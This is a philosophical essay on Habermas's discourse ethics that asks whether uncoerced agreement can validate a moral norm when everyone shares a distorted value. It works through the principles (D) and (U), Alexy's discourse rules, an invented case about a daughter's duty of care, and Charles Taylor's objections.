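# Can free agreement show that a moral norm is valid when the participants' shared values are distorted?

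## Habermas's test for moral norms and the problem of shared values

Discourse ethics is a theory in moral philosophy about how people can find out whether a moral norm is valid. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, developed it in a series of essays from 1983 onward. A norm is a rule about what people must or must not do, and anyone who proposes one claims that it binds everyone it addresses. Habermas argues that this claim is justified only if everyone affected by the norm could accept the norm in an argument free of coercion, where only the quality of the reasons decides the outcome.

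Such a test deals well with rules that some people impose on others, since the others can refuse. It is less clear how the test handles a rule that everyone accepts because they share a faulty value. Suppose all the members of a group grew up valuing obedience above everything else. They may freely agree to rules that they would reject if they had seen more of life or had thought harder about what they lose by obeying. Whether their agreement shows that the rules are valid depends on what we expect agreement to prove and on what makes a value faulty.

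### What Habermas wanted

Habermas knew from experience that a whole society can go wrong together. He grew up in provincial western Germany, in a family that he later said had adapted passively to the Nazi regime. In 1944 the regime called him up to help man the defences on the western front. A year later, he learned what it had done from broadcasts of the Nuremberg trials and documentaries about the concentration camps. "We had been living in a politically criminal system," he recalled, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. Renn (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary for the Max Planck Society, places him in the generation that lived through National Socialism and then through the deliberate silence of the postwar years.

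Habermas's moral theory starts from a different worry, though. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) asks whether anyone can still justify a morality of equal respect and mutual responsibility once its religious foundation has collapsed. He rejects the sceptic's view that moral judgments are neither right nor wrong because there are no moral facts for them to match, but he does not answer the sceptic by claiming that such facts exist. Statements about the world describe how things are, while moral judgments concern what people should do, so the two cannot be correct in quite the same way. But anyone who makes either kind of claim owes reasons to those who dispute it, and those reasons may be good or bad.

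To show where such reasons could come from, Habermas tells a stylised story about a community that has lost its common ethos. Its members still have conflicts they regard as moral, and argue about them, but they no longer agree on the underlying norms. They want neither violence nor a mere truce, so they first try to work out together, without religion, what a good life is for people like them. They fail because their deepest commitments lead them to rival ideas of it. All they still share is the practice of arguing with one another, and Habermas proposes to base morality on that. If argument has a form that is impartial among rival ideas of the good life, then the norms that survive it can convince people who share no such idea.

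Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is, roughly, the command to act only on a rule that one could will as a law for everyone. A person can apply it alone, by imagining himself in the place of others. Habermas thinks Kant could trust one person's imagination that far only because he tacitly assumed that people's lives and interests are much alike. Where they differ, each person has to examine the norm from his own understanding of himself and the world, and the others have to hear what he finds. Other people therefore take part in the argument partly to supply what one person's imagination leaves out. It seems to follow that they can do this only to the extent that they differ. When people disagree about a great deal but share the value that decides the case, Habermas's reasons for preferring a conversation to a solitary test are weaker than usual.

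### Claims, background and argument

Habermas builds the theory on an account of ordinary speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he holds that every utterance carries three validity claims, or things the speaker implicitly vouches for: that what the speaker asserts is true, that it is right to say or demand it, and that the speaker is sincere. If someone tells a colleague "you promised to be here at nine", the colleague can deny having promised, deny that the promise still binds after what has happened since, or doubt that the speaker minds. Disputes over moral norms concern the claim to rightness.

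Most such claims are never disputed. People rely on what Habermas calls the lifeworld, the shared stock of meanings, roles and norms that they absorb as they grow up and that forms the background to what they do and say. They seldom discuss it, and they assume that there are good reasons for it. When somebody breaks a promise, the others ask for a justification or an apology. If the answer calls the norm itself into question, the parties have to stop acting and start arguing. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for argument about a disputed claim that aims at agreement for good reasons.

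People cannot examine the whole lifeworld at once, because some of it has to stay in place for their discussion to make sense. They can question any particular part of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and revise or reject what they have inherited, but something has to prompt them to do so. A norm that people keep breaking attracts attention, while a value that causes no conflict may go unquestioned for generations.

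Habermas distinguishes values from norms. A value is a view of what is good or worth having. People can hold a value such as hospitality more or less strongly, and a value that matters in one culture may mean little in another. A norm, such as a prohibition on torture, is either binding or not. Values can motivate people to do what they already see is right, but on Habermas's account they cannot ground an obligation by themselves.

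Habermas also separates two kinds of question that everyday English does not clearly distinguish. Ethical questions, in his special sense, are about what is good for me or for us, such as whether a profession suits a person's character, or whether a policy fits a country's history and the kind of people its citizens want to be. The answers hold for that person or that country. Moral questions are about what is equally good for all, and their answers bind everyone. (He adds pragmatic questions, about the best means to a goal one already has.) A valid moral norm takes priority over any conflicting ethical value, however dear that value is to a community.

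Many critics doubt that Habermas can keep values and norms apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Seyla Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy, Hilary Putnam and Matthias Kettner among those who argue that values enter into his idea of a valid norm. Habermas himself conceded a "remnant of the good at the core of the right", but did not regard this as damaging. He also held that the same norm can raise different kinds of question, so the participants have to work out which kind they face. That is easiest when at least one of them does not share the value in question. People who all hold it may well mistake a conviction about how *we* live for a reason that binds everyone, because no one present treats it as one conviction among several.

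### The two principles

Habermas put the test into two principles and reworded both over the years. The discourse principle, (D), has this content in its 1992 form:

(D) A norm of action is valid only if everyone whom it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse.

In 1983 he had called (D) the principle of discourse ethics. By 1992 he meant it to cover legal norms as well as moral ones, and left it to the universalization principle, (U), to say what the requirement comes to in morality. In the 1996 version:

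(U) A moral norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

How Habermas gets from the first principle to the second has long been disputed, but for the problem of shared values their wording matters at least as much as the derivation. Under the first, (D), a norm is valid "only if" everyone affected could accept it in a rational discourse. This rules out norms that someone affected could not accept, but it does not establish that the remaining norms are valid. For this reason the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats (D) as a device that mainly exposes invalid norms. The second principle is much stronger if it is worded with "if and only if", because everyone's acceptance is then also sufficient for validity. The 1998 English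 text has "is valid when", which leaves unclear whether acceptance is sufficient; the stronger phrase comes from an amended translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An error in a value that everyone shares does the most harm when acceptance is taken to establish validity. If agreement were only necessary, a bad norm could still pass the test, but passing would not entitle anyone to call it valid.

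Both principles refer to what people "could" accept in an argument that meets certain conditions, not to a vote that has taken place. The main conditions are that nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to speak, and participants are sincere and free from coercion. An actual meeting can at best approximate these conditions, and anyone who discovers that it broke one of them has grounds to doubt its result.

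(U) also requires that the parties accept a norm because they are convinced by reasons that carry weight from everyone's side. Habermas distinguishes this kind of agreement from a contract, which parties may sign for different private motives, each because the terms suit it. The requirement rules out bargaining. It is harder to rule out a reason that everyone finds convincing because of a value they all share, since within the group it looks exactly like a reason that carries weight from every side.

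The phrase "interests and value-orientations" is a late addition. In 1983 Habermas wrote only of the satisfaction of everyone's interests. He added values so that the argument would not push aside the self-understanding of particular people or groups. He also required participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language they use to do it. So he does not treat people's account of their own needs as fixed. Values affect how people interpret their interests, and on his view candour about those values helps the argument. The demand for revision is the nearest thing in the wording of (U) to a safeguard against a faulty shared value, but it requires only willingness, and willing people may still hear no rival description that would give them a reason to revise their own.

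Finally, the test covers only the consequences that participants can foresee. No real group has unlimited time or complete knowledge, and Habermas accepted that participants may misjudge a norm when they justify it and later meet situations they had not imagined. He expected people to reconsider the argument for a norm in light of their experience applying it. Under his theory, a group can therefore argue well and still be wrong at first.

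### What agreement might certify

To say that free agreement certifies a norm is ambiguous, and the ambiguity runs through Habermas's own texts.

Habermas's test could mean that agreement makes a norm right, which is the constitutive reading. Habermas says that when people who argue well accept a factual statement, their acceptance only indicates that it is true. Ice is thin or thick whatever they conclude. But their acceptance of a norm "makes a constructive contribution" to its validity. He later went further and wrote that "ideally warranted assertability is what we mean by moral validity". In other words, for a norm to be right is for it to stand up to argument under ideal conditions, and there is no further fact about its rightness that such an argument could get wrong. Only ideal agreement makes a norm right, however. An actual group's agreement can still be mistaken, because the group's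 discussion may differ from the ideal in ways that affect the result.

Agreement could instead be a sign that the norm is right, as a high thermometer reading is a sign of fever but not the fever itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this evidential reading for (D), holding that a consensus reached in the right way is a good indication of validity but does not constitute or guarantee it. Parts of Habermas's own account also suggest this reading. He says in a single sentence that agreement expresses both the fallible reason of people trying to convince one another and the freedom of people who make the norms they are to live under. Agreement is therefore supposed to involve both discovery and construction. Some interpreters concluded that he must tacitly believe in moral facts, which he denied, and whether he can consistently combine discovery with construction remains in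 dispute.

A third possibility is that agreement makes it legitimate to enforce a rule, whatever its moral quality. Law, unlike morality, is enforced by police and courts, and Habermas gives it a principle of its own: a statute is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a lawmaking process that is open to argument and itself legally constituted. Legitimacy in this sense differs from moral rightness. A parliament may pass a tax law by a fair and open procedure, and citizens may have good reason to comply, even though the law treats some of them unjustly and a later parliament ought to repeal it. Habermas wants legitimate law to harmonise with morality, but he does not treat law as a branch of morality.

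A faulty value that all the participants share threatens each of these claims differently. If agreement is evidence that a norm is valid, the shared value can make that evidence unreliable. If agreement makes a law legitimate, the value may make the law wrong without removing the authorities' right to apply it. The problem is most awkward for the constitutive reading, on which agreement in an ideal discourse is what makes a norm valid, because a defender must hold either that the faulty value kept the discourse from being ideal or that the value was not faulty.

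### What it is for a value to be distorted

Here, people's values or perceptions are distorted if correcting a fault in how they were formed, or in what they leave out, would change those people's verdict on a norm. Critics who complain of distortion mean at least two different things by it.

People who call a value distorted sometimes mean that others hold it because of power or ignorance. Either those who benefit from the value taught it to those it harms, or the people who hold it lack a fact that would have made them reconsider. We can investigate this without first deciding whether the value is good, by asking who taught it, who gained, and what people would think if the pressure ended or they learned the missing fact. The last question is essential because a bad origin alone proves little. A king may teach his subjects honesty because honest subjects are easier to tax, but his motive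 doesn't make honesty a worse value. If they would still prize honesty after learning of his motive, and would still reach the same verdicts, their value is not distorted in this sense. Habermas has some basis for addressing this kind of distortion, because he wants to keep both internal and external coercion out of argument, and a value instilled by power might count as internal coercion.

At other times the complaint is that the value is mistaken. Nobody gained by teaching it and nobody lacks information, yet people who hold it give something too much weight or leave out something that matters. To correct it, they would have to see what they had overlooked. This charge is harder to place in Habermas's theory, since every condition he sets for the argument may have been met. It is also harder to state. A moral realist, who thinks that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone would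 agree to, can call a value mistaken even if people would endorse it after the best possible argument. Someone who accepts the constitutive reading can only mean that a better argument, with more perspectives or more time, would have led people to give the value up. Two critics who object to the same unanimous verdict in the same words may therefore be making different claims.

### An invented case: the twelve and the daughters

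In an invented case, twelve members of a community, including daughters, meet to decide whether an unmarried daughter must give up paid work to care for her parents. We assume for now that they represent everyone the norm affects. All of them are free to speak and do so. Nobody threatens anyone or hides an opinion, and there is no penalty for saying "no". They discuss what would happen if every family followed the norm: the parents would have good care and company, the household would lose a wage, and the daughter would often be tired.

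All twelve rank family devotion above everything else, so the losses look small to them. No one counts a daughter's wish for work of her own as an interest that the norm would damage, and the daughters do not raise it. If they have ever had the wish, they saw it as a passing mood that would be embarrassing to bring up in a serious discussion. The twelve vote unanimously for the norm as a duty, and they think that a daughter who kept her job would be doing wrong.

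This looks like hidden value convergence, which is agreement that comes from a value all the participants share and none has noticed or questioned. The facts given so far do not settle whether that value is also distorted. Perhaps fathers and brothers taught devotion to generations of girls because it spared the men the nursing. Perhaps nobody in the community has met a woman who both kept her work and looked after her parents, and they all wrongly believe it cannot be done. Perhaps no one profited and no one is ignorant of anything, but the twelve give devotion more weight than it deserves. Or they may be right to rank it where they do, and the outsider who is troubled by their verdict may come from a place where everyone ranks paid work too high and nobody has noticed.

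## Setting the conditions for uncoerced argument

The twelve heard everyone who came, and nobody lied to or threatened anyone. Whether that makes their argument free depends on Habermas's rules for argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes several levels of rules. Rules of logic forbid speakers to contradict themselves or change the meaning of their words halfway through. Other rules make a discussion a joint search for the truth by requiring speakers to assert only what they believe and, when asked for reasons, to give some or say why they won't. Finally, rules against coercion and inequality should leave the outcome to the "unforced force of the better argument".

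Habermas took his examples of the rules against coercion and inequality from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher. They run roughly as follows:

- (1) Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- (2a) Anyone may question any assertion.
- (2b) Anyone may introduce any assertion.
- (2c) Anyone may express attitudes, desires and needs.
- (3) Neither external nor internal coercion may keep a speaker from using the rights in (1) and (2).

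Habermas offers these as a sample and nowhere gives a complete list.

### What each rule excludes

Rule (1) stops people from settling a matter without those who might object. We can check for a breach by comparing the people who took part with the people who could have. If a town council bans street trading and keeps the traders out of the meeting, the comparison reveals the breach. The rule admits anyone who can speak and act, whether or not the norm affects them, but it doesn't cover a parent with advanced dementia, whom the norm may affect a great deal. It also does little to include people nobody thought of. There may be a woman who kept her job and nursed her parents, and the twelve could have learned something from her. They didn't keep her out; she was absent because she had never heard of their meeting and they didn't know about her.

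Under rule (2a), no claim is protected from doubt. We can detect a breach when somebody expresses a doubt and the others treat it as an offence, as when the chair rules it out of order or an uncle asks what kind of daughter would say such a thing. If nobody expresses a doubt, we have nothing to observe. The rule also concerns assertions, and the twelve never need to assert that family devotion comes first. They all take it for granted, so it never comes up for dispute.

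Rule (2b) is meant to prevent control of the agenda. Suppose the organisers had let the twelve discuss only *which* daughter should stay at home. Everyone might have spoken freely on that question but had no chance to suggest that the brothers share the work or that the family hire a nurse. A proposal that somebody made but the organisers never put to the meeting would be evidence of a breach.

Rule (2c) covers wants and needs, such as wanting to get out of the house, that are not opinions about the norm. Without it, a group could decide what is good for someone and never hear from her what she wants. Laughter may be enough to break this rule, and so may a settled habit of treating some needs as too private or trivial to mention. A record of the meeting will sometimes show the laughter but is less likely to show the habit, because people who know about the habit don't raise those needs.

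All the rules under (1) and (2) grant permissions, and participants can leave a permission unused without breaking a rule. So when no one at a meeting questions a value, an observer can't tell from the silence alone whether the participants were unable to question it or didn't want to.

Rule (3) is supposed to help with this, at least where the pressure comes from other people. Threats and bribes break it, and so does a landlord's power over tenants in the same discussion. One way to detect such pressure is to change the conditions and see whether people change their answers. If tenants back the landlord's proposal on a show of hands but reject it in a secret ballot, something other than reasons influenced their public vote. The twelve would vote the same way in secret. It is harder to say whether something *internal* coerced them, because Habermas's phrase can mean two different things,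 and the answer may depend on which he means.

### Finding the rules by trying to deny them

Habermas thinks that people already rely on such rules whenever they argue seriously, and that we can identify them by trying to deny them. The denial should produce a performative self-contradiction, in which what a speaker says conflicts with what he has to take for granted in order to say it. The usual example is the philosopher G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without my believing it. But when I assert that it is raining, I imply that I believe it, and then I deny that I do.

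Suppose a landlord reports, "We have convinced ourselves that the new rents are fair to everyone, and we made sure that no tenant got a word in." If he had said that he and his friends had *decided* on the rents, he would merely sound high-handed. But by saying "convinced", he claims that reasons moved him, while admitting that he shut out the people most likely to offer reasons on the other side. To make sense of his own claim, he would have to assume something like rule (1).

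Opinions differ on how much this test proves. Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague, hoped to give a minimal ethics an "ultimate" justification by showing that its norms follow directly from what anyone who communicates must presuppose. The philosopher Christoph Lumer reports that Habermas attempted the same thing in a manuscript but dropped the attempt before publication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas's settled view is that the test identifies the rules of discourse but does not justify them.

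Even as a way of identifying rules, the test depends on someone noticing that a sentence sounds odd. An Athenian citizen might have said that the assembly, with no slave present, had convinced itself by free argument that slavery was just, and noticed nothing odd, because he did not believe that slaves had anything to contribute. Habermas could answer that the citizen accepts the rule but is wrong about whom it covers. That seems right to me as a reading of the rule, but it would not help the Athenians, who would all have made the same mistake.

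### From the rules to (U)

Rules for arguing are not yet a test for norms. Habermas proposed in 1983 to get from one to the other by a logical derivation of the universalization principle, (U), from two premises:

- (P1) Anyone who argues seriously presupposes the rules of discourse.
- (P2) Anyone who argues about a norm has at least a weak idea of what it is to justify one.
- (C) Therefore, anyone who argues seriously about a norm is committed to (U).

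He then inferred the discourse principle, (D), from (U), though how he meant to do so remains unclear.

The test of performative self-contradiction supports (P1). Habermas deliberately kept (P2) thin to convince a moral sceptic, who would grant nothing that already sounded like morality. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas sketches how the conclusion might follow. If the participants exclude nobody and everyone has the same right to speak, then only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome. If there is also no deception or coercion, nothing except reasons can influence it. Since the participants all aim at agreement and expect the same of one another, they accept the norm jointly.

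The argument depends mostly on the move from an equal right to speak to equal weight for everyone's interests, and it is doubtful that the rules support this move. In a village where everybody, newcomers included, believes that the founding families' wishes should count double, the newcomers might come to the meeting, speak as often as they like, explain what they need, and then sincerely agree that their needs matter less. They would have used every right on Alexy's list, yet the reasons that settled the matter would not have given their interests equal weight. A defender of Habermas may reply that the newcomers would have refused in a better argument. Perhaps they would, but the rules as listed don't guarantee it.

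(P2) also has a problem under either of two readings of "justifying a norm". If it just means giving reasons for the norm that others might accept, people could justify a norm by citing scripture or the custom of their ancestors, without ever considering its consequences for anyone's interests. If it means showing that the norm serves the interests of everyone it affects, (U) follows easily, but only because (P2) already contains most of it, and the sceptic has no reason to grant so much.

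Even the word "jointly" is disputed. It could mean that each person judges the norm separately and the judgments coincide, or that the participants form a single judgment together. The philosopher Christopher McMahon thinks Habermas means a single joint judgment, and that this is incoherent. If everyone must wait for everyone else before judging, nobody has a reason to judge the norm from their own point of view. The norm also stops being valid as soon as one person departs from it, so the others can no longer tell that person that doing so is wrong.

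Hardly anyone now defends the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names William Rehg as the one possible exception among Habermas's followers. Finlayson argues in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* that the derivation Habermas proposed is impossible.

Other critics objected that the argument was circular because rules about including everyone and treating them as equals already look like moral rules. Habermas replies that they are duties of arguing, not moral duties. Open access to a discussion does not imply that any norm binds everyone, and the ban on coercion applies only to the exchange of arguments. This answers the charge of circularity, but it also makes (U) harder to derive from the rules. A slaveholder could follow every rule while arguing with a slave as an equal, and still keep him enslaved afterward. Habermas says that no moral obligation follows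 from the presuppositions of argument alone.

### Why (U) became a hypothesis

In the 1990s Habermas reversed the order, inferring (U) from the broader (D) of 1992. In this version (D) only expresses what it means to justify a norm impartially once people no longer accept it on the authority of custom. It does not specify how to justify a norm, or even establish whether moral norms can be justified without shared background convictions.

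The people in Habermas's story of the lost ethos need a rule of argument for that, and he offers them (U) as "a proposal arrived at abductively". Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Habermas no longer claims that (U) follows from something the sceptic must accept. The people in the story try it out, and they may be content with it as long as it proves useful and has no counterintuitive results. It should also turn out to select norms that everybody could accept, such as those that express human rights.

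Habermas thinks a theorist must go further. He concedes that in arriving at (U) people may have relied on "a specific conception of the good that is not shared by other cultures". To dispel this suspicion, he appeals to the presuppositions of argument, which he takes to be universal because every society has some practice of arguing and nothing else could replace it. He still calls the step from these presuppositions and (D) to (U) a derivation, but he describes his account of it as a sketch that needs further support. That support comes from his theory of modernization, which explains how societies came to rely less on inherited authority and more on argument. With its help, he thinks (U) can be "rendered plausible".

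That is a much smaller claim than the one Habermas made in 1983. He had set out to show that the moral point of view follows from the conditions for successful communication, and the philosopher Matthias Kettner concludes that this project has in effect disappeared. Finlayson also points out that the moral theory, if true, was supposed to be good evidence for the theory of modernization. If the theory of modernization now has to support (U), (U) can hardly serve as independent evidence for it.

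Testing (U) by its results also protects less against a shared error than it seems to. People who try out (U) have to rely on their own intuitions to judge whether its results are counterintuitive. The twelve could apply it to a daughter's duties, find the resulting norm intuitive, and conclude that (U) works very well.

### Benhabib's moral premises

Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who was at first broadly supportive of discourse ethics, draws a different lesson from the failed derivation. She thinks that (U) is redundant and that (D) is enough, provided we admit that it rests on two moral premises. The first, universal respect, gives everyone capable of speech and action a right to take part in the moral conversation. The second, egalitarian reciprocity, gives everyone in the conversation the same right to raise topics, ask for reasons and question the terms on which it proceeds.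 She calls this a "weak justification programme", which offers reasons to people who already care about treating others as equals without trying to compel agreement from those who don't.

For the village with the founding families, this helps somewhat. Without having to pretend that the villagers contradict themselves, a critic can say that people who respect one another as equals in conversation should find it strange to discount the needs of half the participants. The villagers may still disagree, because Benhabib's premises secure equal standing as a speaker more clearly than equal weight for one's interests. But they would at least be arguing about an explicit moral premise.

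Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, argues that Habermas cannot accept such premises. Benhabib is willing to soften the distinction between justice and the good life, and she allows that a commitment to human rights is partly a product of culture. Habermas drew that distinction sharply to avoid the charge that his morality is just one culture's preference. In Gaon's view, he therefore needs a moral standpoint that is "ethically empty and yet normatively full", and can get one only by relying on metaphysical assumptions he officially rejects, above all a participant unencumbered by any particular way of life. If Gaon is right, Habermas also has moral premises but has not stated them. Charles Taylor thinks that the rules themselves express distinctively modern goods. Benhabib's approach has an advantage at least for catching shared errors, because a premise is easier to question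 once it is written down.

### The ideal speech situation

No actual debate follows all of these rules. In his early work, Habermas called a debate that would follow them all the "ideal speech situation". He meant it as something speakers assume while they argue, not as a goal we might one day reach. If I try to convince you, I treat us both as free to say yes or no for good reasons. If I came to believe that you were agreeing out of fear, I could no longer take your agreement as a sign that my reasons were good. The assumption is usually false to some extent, but speakers cannot drop it without giving up the attempt to convince each other with reasons.

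This kind of ideal is useful mainly to people with a complaint. The traders the council kept out, for example, can point to a condition the council itself relied on when it called its decision reasonable. The ideal is less useful when nobody has a complaint, because it doesn't require anyone to look for one.

Real debates fall short most obviously because they cannot include everyone a moral norm affects, some of whom are not yet born. Thomas McCarthy, who wrote the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), insists that arguments played out in one person's mind are no substitute for real discourse. Yet Habermas has to let participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. Critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that if two people may argue on behalf of everyone else, it is hard to see how this improves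 on one person thinking carefully alone. Adding a second person improves on Kant's solitary test only to the extent that the two people differ.

### Scoring real debates

Political scientists have tried to measure how close a real debate comes to the ideal. The best-known attempt is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger, Spörndli and colleagues (2003) presented in *Measuring Political Deliberation* and tested on a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders read each speech in the transcript and identify passages in which the speaker demands that the chamber should or should not do something. They record whether anyone interrupted the speaker and rate how fully the speaker justified the demand, from giving no reason to giving several, each clearly linked to the conclusion. They also note whether the speaker appeals to the interests of a particular group or to the common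 good.

The coders also assess respect. They record whether speakers express contempt or approval for the people the policy would help, and whether they ignore counterarguments, belittle them, or grant that they have some value. Finally, the coders record whether speakers stick to their positions or propose something both sides might agree on.

The index covers only what coders can observe in a transcript, so two coders can work separately and compare their results. It leaves out sincerity, because a transcript contains what people said and not what they believed. Coders check whether a speaker has linked a reason to a conclusion, but not whether the reason is good. They also can't score objections that nobody made.

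The twelve would probably score well. They let one another finish, gave reasons and connected them to the norm, appealed to the good of whole families, and spoke of daughters with warmth. A coder might give them a lower mark for dealing with counterarguments, if only because there were so few. But counterarguments are rare both when a group has suppressed dissent and when its members have good reason to agree, and the transcript would look much the same either way.

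### What "internal coercion" covers

On a narrow reading, internal coercion is whatever stops a speaker from saying something she would otherwise say, such as fear of a father's anger, shame, or severe shyness in front of a crowd. This reading fits well with Rule (3), which is about coercion that keeps people from *using* their rights. It also fits Habermas's remark that the absence of coercion concerns the process of argument and not relations between people outside it. The rule would then not apply to how a speaker acquired her values.

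On a wide reading, coercion includes the influence of values formed under domination. A woman whom others have trained from childhood to put herself last will agree calmly, without needing to fear anyone, and it is at least arguable that the training determines her answer. Habermas gives some support to this reading. He wants participants' answers to be "motivated solely by the rational force of the better reasons", and an answer that comes from such training may not be. In a passage that Gaon quotes, he even says that moral argument requires "a break with all of the unquestioned truths of an established, concrete ethical life". That is a demand on the participants rather than a definition of coercion, but they could hardly meet it while a value instilled by others still determined their answers.

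The case of the twelve gives different results on the two readings when we check it against the rules. It satisfies rule (1), since we assumed that the twelve represent everyone affected. It also satisfies (2a), because they may question anything, and (2b), because nobody blocks a proposal. It may not satisfy (2c), which protects desires as well as opinions. Nobody in the case hid an opinion, but a daughter may have kept a wish to herself without hiding any opinion about the norm.

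Suppose a daughter has sometimes wished for work of her own but didn't mention it at the meeting. On the narrow reading, whether the argument was free depends on why she didn't. If she thought the wish was important but could not bring herself to say so in front of her father, shame kept her from using her right, and the argument fell short of rule (3) even though nobody at the table did anything to her. A friend who asked her about it afterwards might find this out. If she regarded the wish as a mood that had nothing to do with the question, nothing held her back and the argument was free. She would tell the friend the same thing she told the meeting.

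On the wide reading, we also need to know how she came to see her wish as a mood, so the conversation with her friend does not settle the matter. If fathers and brothers taught her devotion so that they wouldn't have to do the nursing, and she would think differently once she understood this, then there was coercion before the discussion began, and the twelve did not meet rule (3). If the twelve merely don't know that a woman can keep her job and nurse her parents, or give devotion too much weight without anyone having pushed them to, then nobody dominated them, and they kept the rules even on the wide reading. To tell which is true, we would have to ask who nursed the grandparents, who went out to work meanwhile, and what mothers told their daughters about it, but the twelve saw no reason to discuss any of that.

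## Finding the values that the conditions already assume

The twelve brought their devotion to family into the meeting. They also followed rules there that let everyone speak and forbade bullying, and people who insist on such rules seem to value something too. If so, participants share certain values just by taking part, and they may find a mistake in those values even harder to notice than a mistake about devotion to family.

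The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor has pressed this point against Habermas since the 1980s. DeSouza (1998), in *Models of Moral Philosophy*, points out that both want to defeat moral scepticism without metaphysical foundations, and that both think people become moral agents only by growing up in a community. They disagree about whether anyone can work out what is right without already relying on a view of what is good.

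### Taylor's account of goods

Taylor starts by distinguishing two ways of wanting something. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he gives the example of planning to eat a strawberry ice cream after lunch. Someone who stops wanting the ice cream can drop the plan without anyone thinking less of him, but if he stops caring whether he hurts people, the change shows him to be insensitive or brutish. Taylor calls the second kind of valuing "strong evaluation", a term he first used in 1976, according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. When we strongly value something, we think it deserves our commitment whether or not we feel any. The strength of the desire doesn't matter, since a smoker may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes without thinking that he *ought* to smoke.

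Taylor believes nobody can live without strong evaluations. Everyone faces questions about what it is good to do or to be, and people's answers make up much of their sense of who they are. They learn the words for those answers from others. The answers vary greatly between cultures, but he thinks all cultures face the same general kinds of questions. His evidence is a description of how people deliberate and make sense of their lives, which he calls moral phenomenology. He invites anyone who doubts the description to produce a better one.

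Taylor sorts goods by the part they play in a life. Life goods give people's actions a purpose. DeSouza's examples are financial success, artistic expression and family love. Hypergoods are goods that people consider incomparably higher than other goods and use to judge them. Taylor's modern examples are universal justice, benevolence and freedom. A painter committed to universal justice may love her work and still feel she must refuse a patron who pays her with stolen wages. Constitutive goods explain why all these other goods are good. Plato's was the Idea of the Good, a believer's is God, and Kant's was the dignity of human life.

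Family love is a life good for most people, but for the twelve it works as a hypergood. They will say that a daughter who loses interest in embroidery has changed her tastes, but they will call her heartless if she loses interest in her parents. They also judge her wish for paid work by the standard of family love.

Articulating a good means putting into words a value one already lives by. Suppose one of the twelve had said, "We are assuming that devotion matters more than anything else a daughter could do with her life." Nobody would have learned a new fact, but the group could then have questioned the assumption. Someone might have asked why, or thought of an exception. Hearing the words might equally have strengthened everyone's devotion.

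Taylor thinks Habermas has not stated the goods his own theory relies on. Habermas wrote that the universalization principle, (U), makes "razor-sharp cuts" between the good and the just. DeSouza, however, suggests that the rules of discourse already belong partly to the good, because the ban on coercion reflects a devotion to freedom and the equal right to take part reflects a belief in universal justice. Taylor similarly argues that a bill of rights that protects freedom of expression makes sense only in a civilization that regards expression as a good.

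Habermas can answer that the rules bind people whether or not they care about freedom, because anyone who argues relies on them and nothing could take the place of arguing.

### Why the result should override other aims

Even if Habermas is right about this, people in a dispute must still choose between arguing it out and doing something else, such as paying the other side to go away. In a passage that DeSouza quotes, Taylor says he has other aims and interests besides reaching a rational understanding, and asks why he should prefer that one. Only a strong evaluation could give him a reason to. Taylor thinks Habermas's theory convinces modern readers because they already share an idea of human beings in which discussion and rational agreement are central.

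Habermas says that moral theory can explain the point of view from which people judge impartially, but that it "can contribute nothing" to the question of why anyone should be moral. People come to care about morality through their upbringing, and he thinks that experiences of consideration, solidarity and fairness teach them more about it than arguments can. He accepts that when people test a norm in argument, they lift it out of the habits that made them follow it, so their everyday life has to meet the argument "halfway" and supply the motive again. He traces the problem to the loss of religious foundations, because people who no longer act morally in the expectation of salvation can know what is right without wanting to do it.

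Taylor says that he was not asking what gets people to behave well. The division of labour is sensible for that question, because a doctor can establish that a patient should stop smoking without knowing how to make him want to.

### Taylor's reply of 1998

Taylor responded to DeSouza in the same issue of the journal *Eidos*. He grants that different things move people to act morally in different circumstances, and that a good upbringing may be the best way to encourage them to do so. He wants to understand why a moral obligation seems to take precedence over desires and preferences. If nothing had that precedence, we would have no category of the moral, and people who challenge that precedence, as Nietzsche did, end up attacking morality itself.

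He attributes two claims to philosophers who, like Habermas, define what is right by a procedure:

- (a) People can decide moral questions without referring to considerations about the good life.
- (b) Their moral conclusions take precedence over those considerations.

Taylor thinks that if we look closely at what makes moral obligations valid for us, we find the goods that these philosophers rank lower. If he is right, (a) is false, and (b) has nothing to apply to, because a conclusion that rests on a view of the good can hardly outrank all such views.

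Taylor also explains why (a) looks true. Kant and Habermas each devised a criterion of obligation that does not mention the good. Such a criterion may well pick out the right norms without showing what makes them right, just as litmus paper picks out acids without showing what makes them acidic. Taylor thinks a norm that everyone can accept has authority because many modern people, in the West and often elsewhere, have come to believe that human beings as such have a dignity that outweighs differences of creed and culture. They cannot say what this dignity involves without talking about bodily integrity, freedom and flourishing, which are also part of what they mean by a good life. Without that background, he argues, the demand for everyone's acceptance loses its force.

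He then takes up the argument from contradiction, conceding for the sake of discussion that people fall into a "pragmatic paradox" if they call a norm valid while denying others the right to argue about it. "Why should this deter me," he asks, if something much more important is at stake, such as the classless society, the rule of supermen or the final victory of orthodoxy? An inquisitor who believes he is saving souls might admit that he cannot claim to have convinced the heretics he silenced, and think this matters very little compared with their salvation.

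The paradox shows that the inquisitor cannot justify his policy to the people he silences, but it gives him no reason to want to. Habermas would have trouble denying this, because he had already said that no moral obligation follows from the presuppositions of argument alone.

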